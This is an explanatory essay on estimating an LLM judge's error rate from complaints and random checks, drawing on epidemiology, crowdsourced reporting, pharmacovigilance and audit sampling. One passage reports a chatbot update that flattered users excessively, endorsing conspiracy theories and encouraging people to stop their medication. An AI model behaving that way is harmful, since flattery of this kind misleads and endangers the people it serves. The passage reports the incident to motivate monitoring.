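Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had a problem much like the organisation's. They knew how many tests had come back positive, but people mostly got tested because they had symptoms or had been near an infected person. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) calculated what such tests could establish. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so with no assumption about the untested, the possible infection rates spanned more than 99 percentage points. Assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, and making a further assumption about the tests' accuracy, gave a range of 0.1% to 51.7%.

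The corresponding assumption about complaints is that owners are at least as likely to challenge a wrong fail as a right one, so the reporting ratio is at least 1. If that holds, the share of fails that are wrong is at most the overturn rate, 35.3%.

The economist Jörg Stoye added stronger limits. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used a different assumption about test accuracy, which by itself lowered the upper limit for Illinois on the same date to 27.9%. If the odds of getting tested were at least twice as high for infected people as for others, the limit fell to 16.2%. If they were at least five times as high, it fell to 8.9%, though Stoye considers that assumption restrictive. (Stoye compares odds of being tested, whereas the reporting ratio compares probabilities. The two are close when few items get checked: in the example,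 Stoye's version would be 4.3 instead of 4.)

Limits on the reporting ratio narrow the range for the invented organisation in the same way.

| Assumed reporting ratio | Fails that are wrong | All verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 1.2% to 97.8% | 0.36% to 99.3% |
| At least 1 | 1.2% to 35.3% | 0.36% to 80.6% |
| 1 to 20 | 2.7% to 35.3% | 0.8% to 80.6% |
| 2 to 10 | 5.2% to 21.4% | 1.6% to 76.4% |
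| Exactly 4 | 12.0% | 3.6% to 73.6% |

The middle column narrows to a single number, but the right-hand column hardly improves. Nobody challenged any of the 14,000 passes, so even complete knowledge of how owners of fails behave would reveal nothing about wrong passes. PCAOB's *AS 2315* describes the same limitation in accounting, where an auditor who confirms a company's recorded debts cannot expect to discover unrecorded ones. An organisation that wants an overall error rate needs some other way of checking passes.

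The range of possible error rates is much wider without an assumption about which items are likelier to be checked. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes a method that assumes only a cap on how much the chances of selection differ. The paper applies it to 847 students from Chile's Aymara minority who took a national mathematics exam and averaged 502 points. If no Aymara student was more than nine times as likely as another to take the exam, the average would have been between 410 and 591 if all of them had taken it. Among the invented organisation's fails, a ninefold cap in either direction would allow error rates from 5.7% to 83.1%. The method cannot be used for the passes, because it requires every item to have some chance of selection.

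### Who can defend a limit

An organisation gains from assuming a high reporting ratio, because this makes its judge look accurate, and a critic gains from assuming a low one. Neither assumption should carry much weight without evidence, but both have testable consequences.

The last column of the first table lists one of these. A ratio of 20 implies that 45% of the owners with wrong fails complained. Suppose that owners must open the explanation of a verdict before they can challenge it, and that the organisation's access logs show only 30% of owners with a fail opened theirs. Owners with wrong fails would probably have opened theirs about as often as the rest, since they could not yet know that the judge had erred, so at most about 30% of them could have complained. The 72 successful challenges would then imply at least 240 wrong fails, or 4% of all fails, and a reporting ratio no higher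 than about 13. The organisation is in the best position to make this argument because it holds the logs.

Limits can also come from other evidence. Meng suggests using the correlations from one election to guide estimates for the next, and an organisation could likewise use an earlier batch of verdicts for which it had both complaints and reference labels. It might also use studies of who reports errors. Random checks of the current verdicts would provide the most direct evidence.

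Even the modest assumption that the ratio is at least 1 needs justification. It is plausible when owners know their own work well and the judge gives reasons they can assess. It is less plausible when the judge gives no reasons, or when the people it most often wrongly fails are the least able to complain. Stoye notes that the direction of a similar assumption about infections could reverse if getting tested carried a stigma. If the ratio is below 1, the true error rate among fails is higher than the overturn rate.

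Some assumptions largely determine the answer before any data are used. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. Stoye points out that their upper limit on infections could then not have fallen below 40%, whatever the test results. Even if every test had come back negative, 40% of those results might have been wrong. An organisation would make the same mistake if it assumed that at most 5% of unchallenged verdicts were wrong. Those make up 99% of all its verdicts, so the assumption would largely determine the upper limit on its overall error rate. An assumption that limits how people complain avoids this, because it does not restrict the error rate directly.

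When the two sides cannot agree on a limit, the organisation can report how high the ratio would have to be for its claim to hold. Claiming that fewer than 10% of its fails are wrong requires a reporting ratio above 4.9, and claiming fewer than 5% requires one above 10.4. This is a form of *sensitivity analysis*, which tests how a conclusion changes under different assumptions. Manski and Molinari criticise the usual practice of trying a few strong assumptions, none of which may be realistic. Reporting thresholds avoids this problem because readers can compare them with whatever range they find credible. An organisation that wants to rely on one limit should commit to it before the reviewer decides the challenges, so nobody can suspect it of choosing the limit to suit the result.

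### Two groups of checkers

When two groups search the same verdicts for errors, the overlap between their lists gives some idea of how many errors both have missed. Suppose the organisation publishes its verdicts and two groups of volunteers look for errors. The first group finds 60 and the second finds 50, with 10 on both lists. The second group has therefore found 10 of the first group's 60, or one in six. If it found one in six of all errors, the total would be 6 × 50 = 300. The two lists contain 100 different errors, so about 200 would remain undiscovered.

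The method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 study of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. The mathematician George Pólya applied it to proofreaders in 1975, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) sets out his argument and makes it rigorous. If a text contains *e* errors and two proofreaders find shares *p* and *q* of them, they will list about *pe* and *qe* errors. If they work independently, about *pqe* errors will be on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives an estimate of *e*. The calculation doesn't require knowing *p* or *q*, so the method suits an auditor who doesn't know what share of errors people notice.

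The estimate is rough when the lists are short. If there are 300 errors, the overlap between these two lists could easily fall anywhere from 5 to 15 by chance, giving estimates from 600 down to 200. Klazar proves that the formula becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, but the proof doesn't guarantee accuracy for lists this short. Webster and Kemp found that the standard formulas had given substantially wrong estimates in some published applications.

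A more serious problem is that some errors are easier to notice than others. The judge in the example gave 1,420 wrong verdicts. Suppose 300 of these are glaring, as when it fails a report for lacking a summary that is on the first page, while the other 1,120 would take an expert an hour to recognise. Two groups that find only glaring errors, one finding a fifth of them and the other a sixth, will produce lists of 60 and 50 with 10 in common. The estimate of 300 is then correct for the glaring errors but omits the other 1,120.

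Less extreme differences also bias the estimate. Whenever both groups tend to notice the same errors, their lists overlap more than those of independent searchers would. The formula divides by the overlap, so the estimate comes out too low. For instance, if both groups consist of owners complaining about fails, wrong passes will be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

Other problems push the estimate up. If two groups divide the verdicts between them, their lists will overlap little even if they miss few errors, and the estimate will be too high. False finds also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the second group's 50 supposed errors are really correct verdicts, and none of those 10 is on the first group's list, the estimate should be 240 instead of 300. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect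 when counting how often one file used material from another in a very large computer-checked proof. About 18% of the uses that a simple text search found were false, and the capture–recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

An auditor can deal with false finds by having a reviewer check every reported error, and can keep the two groups from dividing the work by having both search the same verdicts separately. The remaining bias is then probably downwards, so a sensible reading of the result is "probably at least 300, with a wide margin for chance".

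Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after people inspect a design. As Takamatsu and colleagues recount, the first study covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Later researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents to compare the estimates with the true counts. An auditor could similarly plant known wrong verdicts among the judge's real ones, but the test would be too easy if the planted errors were more obvious than the judge's own.

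### What complaints do prove

If a reliable reviewer confirms 72 complaints, the judge gave at least 72 wrong verdicts, regardless of who chose to complain. This minimum can refute some published claims. If the organisation had advertised an error rate below 0.3%, its own appeals would refute it, since 72 errors in 20,000 verdicts is already 0.36%. The appeals would also refute a claim that fewer than 1% of fails were wrong. But they could not refute a claimed error rate of 2%, even though the true rate is 7.1%.

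Confirmed errors give a minimum error rate only if we know how many verdicts the judge issued. Public databases of AI failures often lack such totals. Srivastava and Sah (2026) note in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that these databases favour highly visible events, and that researchers would need to know how many systems were in use to turn the incidents into rates. Without that total, confirmed reports establish only a minimum number of failures.

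Complaints can also show which kinds of items to sample at random, as they did with the third-grade essays in Texas. The PCAOB lets auditors pick items that look suspicious or have a history of error, but it doesn't let them project the results to the items they did not pick.

If the organisation claimed that its judge made no mistakes, none of this arithmetic is needed to refute the claim. One confirmed error is enough, even if it is unrepresentative. A glaring error can also discredit other claims. If the organisation said that a person reviewed every fail, and the judge failed a report for lacking a summary that is plainly there, then either nobody reviewed that fail or the reviewer was careless. A subtle error would be much weaker evidence of this, because a careful reviewer might have missed it too.

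The critic is right about the claim and may well be right to distrust whoever made it. But a few glaring errors don't show that the judge is often wrong, or that it is worse than the people it replaced. A judge with an error rate of 0.1% would still give about 20 wrong verdicts in 20,000, and a few of those might be glaring. The same few examples could also come from a judge that was wrong 7.1% of the time.

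## Who reports errors, and who stays silent?

An organisation needs the reporting ratio to turn an overturn rate into an error rate, but it cannot estimate that ratio from complaints alone. City governments and drug regulators have a similar problem, because they learn of fallen trees and side effects mainly from people who choose to report them. Researchers in both fields have estimated how much goes unreported, usually by using information besides the number of reports.

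### Repeat reports of the same problem

Between mid-2017 and mid-2020, the public sent New York City's parks department 223,416 requests about street trees. A neighbourhood with few requests might have healthy trees or residents who seldom report problems. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove that an analyst who keeps only one report per incident cannot distinguish between these explanations.

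They solve this by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch is there, so if no more reports arrive before the city inspects it, the reason must be that people didn't report it, not that there was nothing to report. The rate of further reports therefore measures how readily people report a problem that exists.

Suppose the city inspects three fallen branches 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report of each, and receives one, two and three further reports in those periods. That makes six reports in 60 days, or one every ten days. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the first report also took about ten days on average to arrive. The first reports are excluded from the six because every incident on the list has one, so counting them would overstate how quickly residents report. The same rate also gives the share of problems that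 nobody reports. A branch that lies in the street for 20 days, twice the average delay, has a chance of e⁻², or about 14%, of going unreported.

Liu and colleagues estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, which are often underground, the delays were 111 and 221 days respectively. Even after the researchers allowed for the type and severity of problems, some neighbourhoods reported them three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster where incomes were higher and where more residents were white or had college degrees. Simple counts would have been misleading, since neighbourhoods with more reported incidents per tree tended, if anything, to report slightly more slowly.

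The steady-rate model alone did not fit the data, because too many incidents received no second report. The researchers added a separate component for these. It covered about 66% of incidents, and the delays quoted above exclude it. The comparison between boroughs is therefore probably more reliable than the delays themselves.

The method works for problems that several people can come across independently, such as fallen trees. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. A verdict that only its owner sees is private in this sense. Several people can independently find errors in published verdicts, such as fact-checks or benchmark results, so an organisation that publishes them should keep duplicate complaints instead of deleting them.

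### Floods that nobody reported

Some problems cluster, which gives another way to interpret silence. If a neighbourhood reports no flooding after a storm but every neighbourhood around it does, it probably flooded too. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, applied this reasoning to the 2,221 census tracts of New York City. Their model gives each tract a hidden state, flooded or dry, and makes flooding more likely when adjacent tracts are flooded. The probability that a flooded tract produces a report depends on its population, income, racial composition and other characteristics.

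They fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours of Hurricane Ida in 2021, during which 177 tracts reported floods, and used it to predict which tracts would report over the following days. When comparing a tract that later reported with one that did not, the model ranked the reporting tract higher 68% of the time. Two methods that used geography but ignored under-reporting did so 63% and 65% of the time. Using combined data from three storms, the researchers estimated that the reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents.

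These gaps are less certain than the finding that many floods went unreported. A version of the model that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere also scored 68%. The test compared the model with later reports because nobody had a full list of the floods.

People in tracts with more renters reported floods less readily in one study but tree problems more readily in the other. The difference may be partly because renters often live in crowded areas, where more people pass each tree. An organisation should therefore be wary of using a reporting rate from another setting.

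An LLM judge's errors can cluster as well, for instance when its prompt misdescribes one assignment. An auditor could treat items from the same assignment as neighbours and suspect that unchallenged fails are wrong when many challenges to their neighbours succeeded. Agostini and colleagues assume that nobody reports a flood that did not happen, but 132 of the 204 challenges in the invented example were mistaken. The auditor would therefore have to count only the 72 that the reviewer upheld.

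### How much goes unreported in medicine

Medical researchers have often measured under-reporting directly. They monitor a group of patients closely, record every adverse drug reaction, and check how many reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that the median share of reactions missing from the reporting system was 94%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

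The owners in the invented example report a similarly small share of errors. They challenge 72 of the 1,420 wrong verdicts, so 95% go unreported. But an auditor who knew only the medical figures could not have calculated the total of 1,420 from the 72 confirmed errors. Those 72 would imply 400 errors in total if 82% went unreported, 1,200 if 94% did, and 3,600 if 98% did.

Severity alone evidently does not determine whether people report an adverse drug reaction. In five studies of general practice, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases had reached the national monitoring programme. At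 a single Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions.

Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies of why patients do not report adverse drug reactions. The most common reason, found in ten studies, was that patients did not recognise the reaction, did not know they could report it, or did not know how. Six studies found complacency, such as a belief that only safe drugs reach the market, and six found that patients thought reporting was too much work or never got round to it. In all three studies that found a link with education, more educated people were more likely to report.

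The respondents in this research were self-selected too. The largest of the 13 studies had 4,981 participants but a response rate of only 6%, and none of the 13 described the people who did not respond. People who ignore a questionnaire about reporting may well never report anything.

### Looking for over-represented combinations

Because so much is missing, drug and device regulators seldom use reports alone to calculate how often a problem occurs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices, and its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* says that these reports cannot establish how common a problem is, because of under-reporting, inaccurate reports, unverified causes and a lack of information about how often people use each device.

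Analysts instead use *disproportionality analysis*: they look for combinations that appear more often than expected from the rest of the database. With drugs, they compare how often reports about one drug mention a side effect with how often reports about all other drugs mention it. The same calculation works for complaints about a judge. Suppose 71 of the 204 challenges in the invented example concern lab reports, and some owners allege that the judge overlooked a section of their work.

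| | Alleges an overlooked section | Other complaint | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab reports** | 30 | 41 | 71 |
| **Other items** | 19 | 114 | 133 |

The *reporting odds ratio* is (30/41) divided by (19/114), or about 4.4. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule that such a ratio deserves attention when there are at least three reports of the combination and the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 1. The interval here runs from about 2.2 to 8.6, so somebody should examine how the judge reads lab reports.

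The calculation doesn't require a count of verdicts. Its result also stays the same if owners of lab reports complain twice as readily about everything, since the 30 and the 41 would both double. Its limitation is that it compares complaints only with other complaints, so if the judge overlooked sections equally often in every kind of item, the ratio would be about 1 no matter how often it overlooked them. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that a high ratio does not measure risk, and they criticise the many published papers that treat it as if it did.

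Publicity can also create a false pattern. According to the CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, people who hear about vaccine side effects may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. If a widely shared post claimed that the judge skips sections in lab reports, the 30 in the table could rise even if the judge hadn't changed.

Analysts can learn more from reports when they know how often people used a product and when somebody has a duty to report. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) found 10,624 reports about surgical robots in the FDA's device database for 2000 to 2013. About 98% came from manufacturers and distributors, and 2% were voluntary. The manufacturer had published the number of operations, so the researchers could calculate rates. From 2007 to 2013, there were 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 heart,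 chest, head and neck operations, and 5.7 per 100,000 in other specialties.

They treated their counts as lower bounds, and the comparison depends on under-reporting being similar across specialties. But reporting rates would have to differ about ninefold to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely for deaths that manufacturers must report by law. Heart surgery is also inherently riskier, so the gap does not show that the robots were at fault.

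### From over-represented groups to relative risk

A group of computer scientists at Berkeley has worked out when over-representation among reports does show that a group suffers more harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the probability that a person reports harm divided by the probability that the person suffered it. Mistaken reports count too. For fails in the invented example, the ratio is 204/720, or about 0.28. (This differs from the reporting ratio, which compares how often owners challenge wrong and right fails.)

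Suppose that lab reports make up 20% of all fails but 35% of challenges. They are then over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Two things could cause this: the judge may wrongly fail lab reports more often, or their owners may file more challenges for each wrong fail. The two effects multiply:

*over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ overall report-to-incidence ratio)*

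*Relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the overall rate. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the overall one, its relative risk is at least β/b. Suppose owners of lab reports file at most 25% more challenges per wrong fail than owners in general, so b is 1.25. With β = 1.75, the share of fails that are wrong is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as high for lab reports as for items overall.

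That assumes the 35% is exact. With only 204 challenges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 41%, so a cautious auditor would claim only that the relative risk is at least about 1.1.

The auditor also has to know what share of all fails are lab reports. Dai and colleagues' method requires knowing the composition of what they call the *reference population*, the people or items that could have generated a report. An organisation with a complete log of verdicts has this information, but an outside critic often does not.

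Even then, the result is only relative. A relative risk of 1.4 means that 16.8% of fails on lab reports are wrong if 12% of all fails are wrong, but 4.2% if 3% of all fails are wrong. The challenges are consistent with both. To get an actual rate, the auditor must know how often people with and without a real grievance complain. In one of the paper's examples, a group reports 1.5 times as often as the population average. If its harmed members report at twice that average and its unharmed members at the average, half the group was harmed.

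### Two tests of the method

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid-19 vaccination, taken from VAERS, the US vaccine database. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in order of arrival. With β set to 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, all by 28 March 2021. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, after 241 to 530 reports. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

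This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to examine. They suggest that case studies from early 2021 could have prompted the same choice at the time. They also had to estimate each group's size by multiplying its age group's share of vaccinations by its sex's share.

In their other test, they used 2019 mortgage data from three large American lenders to look for groups whose members were especially likely to be refused a loan despite healthy finances. They had no real complaints to use, so they simulated them in three ways. In the most favourable, 90% of refused applicants with healthy debt levels complained, and only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In another, everyone who was refused complained. The least favourable reversed the first, so most complaints came from people whose refusals were not the kind of harm under study.

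With β at 1.2, the researchers' preferred version of the test needed an average of 403 to 638 complaints to flag a group. The first group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.65 to 1.70 on average. With β at 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 complaints.

One faster version did badly under the least favourable reporting pattern. With β at 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The formula helps to explain this, because one group's report-to-incidence ratio in that simulation was 2.7 times the overall ratio, which made β/b about 0.6, too low for the method to guarantee anything. Because the complaints were simulated, the mortgage test shows how the method behaves under given reporting patterns, but not which pattern an auditor should expect from real people.

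### Reports about AI systems

Few AI systems have a reporting system like VAERS. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted in June 2025) argues that AI systems should have one. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to a predetermined kind of action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The proposal differs from bug bounties, which usually deal with reports one at a time, and from public incident databases, which mostly collect news stories about many systems.

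Dai and colleagues' main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it excessively agreeable. Users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. OpenAI had not identified the problem in its checks before release. But as Dai and colleagues point out, this fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming posts. A less striking fault that affected only a few users might never have attracted attention.

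Earlier studies of users auditing algorithms have a similar limitation. Dai and colleagues describe work by Shen and others (2021) on "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people post about a suspicious result on social media and others check whether it happens to them too. Because users know their own culture or line of work, they notice faults that developers miss. However, the researchers studied cases that were already prominent, so they could not show how many similar faults nobody had posted about. DeVos and others (2022) and Lam and others (2022) found that ordinary users identified clusters of shared problems, some previously unknown, and disagreed with one another in meaningful ways. This disagreement matters for an LLM judge because some complaints will be about verdicts on which careful people differ.

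Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six filters that an incident must pass before it enters a public database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would get through all six. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American customer is far more likely to be recorded than a credit-scoring model's hidden penalty for certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

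Most reports can come from very few people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. What these people happen to read must considerably affect what the database contains.

Counts of incidents can rise while a system improves. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Database entries about chatbots responding badly rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's published figures and other sources to estimate that such conversations had grown from 4 million to 12 million, and bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's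 data to every other chatbot.

### Why an owner challenges a verdict

The evidence suggests that whether an owner reports an LLM judge's error depends mostly on whether they see the verdict, can tell that it is wrong, would gain from a change, and can manage the effort of asking for one. New Yorkers took about fifty times as long to report root and sewer problems as hazardous trees, which were easier to see and more urgent. Many patients did not recognise a drug reaction when they had one. The Texas rescoring fee gave school districts a reason to be selective about which rescores to request.

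To break down the invented example, suppose that 30% of owners with a fail open the judge's explanation. Among those who open it, two thirds of owners with a wrong fail and one sixth of owners with a right fail conclude that the judge erred. Half of the owners who reach that conclusion file a challenge.

| | Wrong fails | Right fails |
|---|---|---|
| All | 720 | 5,280 |
| Owner opens the explanation | 216 | 1,584 |
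| Owner concludes that the judge erred | 144 | 264 |
| Owner files a challenge | 72 | 132 |

The reporting ratio of 4 comes entirely from the third row, because two thirds is four times one sixth. Not every owner opens the explanation or files the challenge, but this reduces complaints by the same proportion in both columns. If the judge gave clearer reasons, more owners might recognise real errors and fewer might see errors where there are none, which would raise the ratio.

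A fee could also raise the overturn rate. Suppose the organisation starts charging for unsuccessful challenges, and this deters owners with weak cases the most. If a quarter of the 144 owners with a real grievance still filed, but only an eighth of the 264 others did, there would be 36 successful challenges and 33 unsuccessful ones. The overturn rate would rise from 35% to 52%, although the judge had not changed.

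These proportions would also differ between groups of owners. If educated owners find it easier to recognise an error and write an appeal, as the studies of patients suggest, appeals will under-represent the judge's mistakes about everyone else. An organisation that fixed only the faults people complained about would then improve the judge mainly for the owners who were already most able to complain.

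Wrong passes are missing from the table because the people who receive them gain nothing by reporting them. Those who would gain, such as an employer who relies on a certificate or a competitor who failed, usually cannot see the verdict or the work behind it. Publishing both, where privacy allows, would let them object. The organisation could also require its own staff to report any wrong pass they find, much as the law requires manufacturers to report deaths involving their devices.

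## How many random checks are enough?

Suppose the organisation with 20,000 verdicts sets the complaints aside, uses a random-number generator to pick ten verdicts from its log, and has a person check them. This is a *simple random sample*, because every verdict has the same chance of selection. If three of the ten are wrong, the best single estimate of the error rate is 30%, over four times the true 7.1%. With only ten checks, chance can put the estimate far off, but because the selection was random, the organisation can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

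### Which error rates would make the result surprising?

If a share *p* of all verdicts are wrong, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors in *n* random checks is

*C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The exact binomial interval, or *Clopper–Pearson interval*, comes from trying this formula on one possible error rate after another and discarding the rates that would make the actual result surprising. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would give three or more errors in ten checks only 1.2% of the time, so 5% is hard to believe. At an error rate of 10% the chance is 7.0%, which is not unusual enough to rule out. A judge that is wrong 80% of the time would almost never give as few as three. If we discard every rate at which a result this high, or this low, has less than a 2.5% chance, the range from 6.7% to 65.2% is left.

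The two 2.5% limits add up to 5%, so this is a 95% interval. Whatever the true error rate, at least 95% of random samples would give an interval that contains it.

An organisation that only wants to show that its error rate is low can put the whole 5% on one side and report an upper limit. Showing that errors are common requires a lower limit instead. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) describes a plan that produces a lower limit for overpayments, because that limit could justify a repayment to the client.

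| Wrong verdicts found | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper limit, 95% one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 60.7% |
| 3 in 100 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 7.6% |
| 30 in 1,000 | 3% | 2.0% to 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 0% to 30.8% | 25.9% |
| 0 in 59 | 0% | 0% to 6.1% | 4.95% |
| 0 in 299 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% | 0.997% |

### The rule of three

When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit is easy to work out by hand. One random check comes back clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* checks all come back clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided limit is the error rate at which this probability is 5%:

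*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. For example, a hundred checks with no errors support an error rate below about 3%.

To claim with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate is under 5%, an organisation needs 59 random checks with no errors. If the error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors would be 4.8% in 59 checks (0.95⁵⁹) and 5.1% in 58 (0.95⁵⁸). To claim a rate under 1%, the organisation needs 299 checks with no errors. At a rate under 1%, its 20,000 verdicts could still include up to 199 wrong ones.

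### Why the number of verdicts hardly matters

For a random sample, it hardly matters that 59 checks cover only 0.3% of 20,000 verdicts. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 verdicts are wrong and the first 58 checks find none of them. The next check then has a 1,000 in 19,942 chance of finding one, or 5.01%, almost the same as the 5% chance at the start. But if the organisation had issued only 100 verdicts, five of them wrong, all five would be among the 42 left after 58 clean checks, and the next check would have a 12% chance of finding one. With only 100 verdicts, 45 clean checks are enough to support "under 5%".

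The *finite-population correction* expresses this for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With *N* verdicts in total,

*standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))*

If the organisation checks 204 of its 20,000 verdicts, the second factor is 0.995, which makes no practical difference. The factor falls to 0.71 if the organisation checks half of them, and to zero if it checks them all. In an example from AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, an auditor needs 64 checks for a population of 100, 90 for 1,000, and 93 for either 5,000 or 100,000. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which sets out how to audit US federal agencies, likewise treats the effect of population size as small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the population.

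### How financial auditors fix the number beforehand

Counting an LLM judge's wrong verdicts involves the same arithmetic as an auditor's test of a *control*, a rule that staff must follow. For example, a company may require a manager to approve every invoice before payment. To find out whether staff follow this rule, auditors inspect a sample of invoices and count the *deviations*, meaning invoices without an approval.

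Before drawing the sample, the auditor chooses a *tolerable rate*, the highest deviation rate at which they could still rely on the control as planned. They also predict the rate they will find, called the *expected rate*, and decide how much risk to accept that the sample will reassure them when the true rate is above the tolerable one. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample itself, and 10% or more when other tests will contribute. When auditors sample amounts of money, the PCAOB calls the risk of wrongly accepting a bad result the "risk of incorrect acceptance".

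With that risk at 5% and no deviations expected, the AICPA guide gives sample sizes of 29 for a tolerable rate of 10%, 74 for 4% and 149 for 2%. The sample size also increases with the expected rate. With a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor needs 59 checks if they expect no deviations, 93 if they expect about 1%, 181 for 2% and 361 for 3%.

Even a good judge makes some errors, so a plan that allows none will often reject it. A judge with a true error rate of 1% would fail the 59-check plan, which allows no errors, 45% of the time. The same judge would fail the 181-check plan, which allows four errors, only 4% of the time. Both plans wrongly accept a judge with a 5% error rate slightly less than 5% of the time, so the extra 122 checks mainly reduce the chance of rejecting a good judge.

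Large auditing firms mostly use the small sampling plans. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six large firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015) and found that the firms typically plan for no deviations when testing controls. The firms' stated inputs imply samples of 22 to 59 items.

Copying these numbers for an LLM judge would be a mistake. Auditors can accept weaker evidence from one sample because they have other evidence about the same accounts, which is the reason GAO/CIGIE give for using 90% confidence instead of 95%. An organisation that has only a spot check lacks that other evidence. Staff may also follow an approval rule almost without exception, whereas 59 checks of a judge that is wrong 7.1% of the time would find no errors only 1.3% of the time.

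All these calculations deal with *sampling risk*, the possibility that the sample differs from the population by chance. The standards separate this from *non-sampling risk*, which covers everything else that could mislead the auditor, such as overlooking a fault in a document. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk, and according to the AICPA guide, no sampling method can measure non-sampling risk. If a checker overlooks one in five wrong verdicts, 59 clean checks support an error rate under 6.2%, not under 5%, and this problem can't be detected from the interval itself.

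### When the sample contains too many errors

In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%. Sixty checks with no deviations may be enough to accept the control, but two deviations are too many. Although two in 60 is only 3.3%, 42% of such samples would contain two or fewer deviations if the true rate were exactly 5%, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

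At 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, GAO/CIGIE allow no deviations in 45 checks, one in 78, two in 105, three in 132 and four in 158. An auditor who planned 45 checks and found one deviation may not check another 33 and use the allowance for 78. These allowances assume that the auditor chose the sample size in advance, and extending the sample this way raises the risk of accepting a control with a 5% deviation rate from about 10% to 14%.

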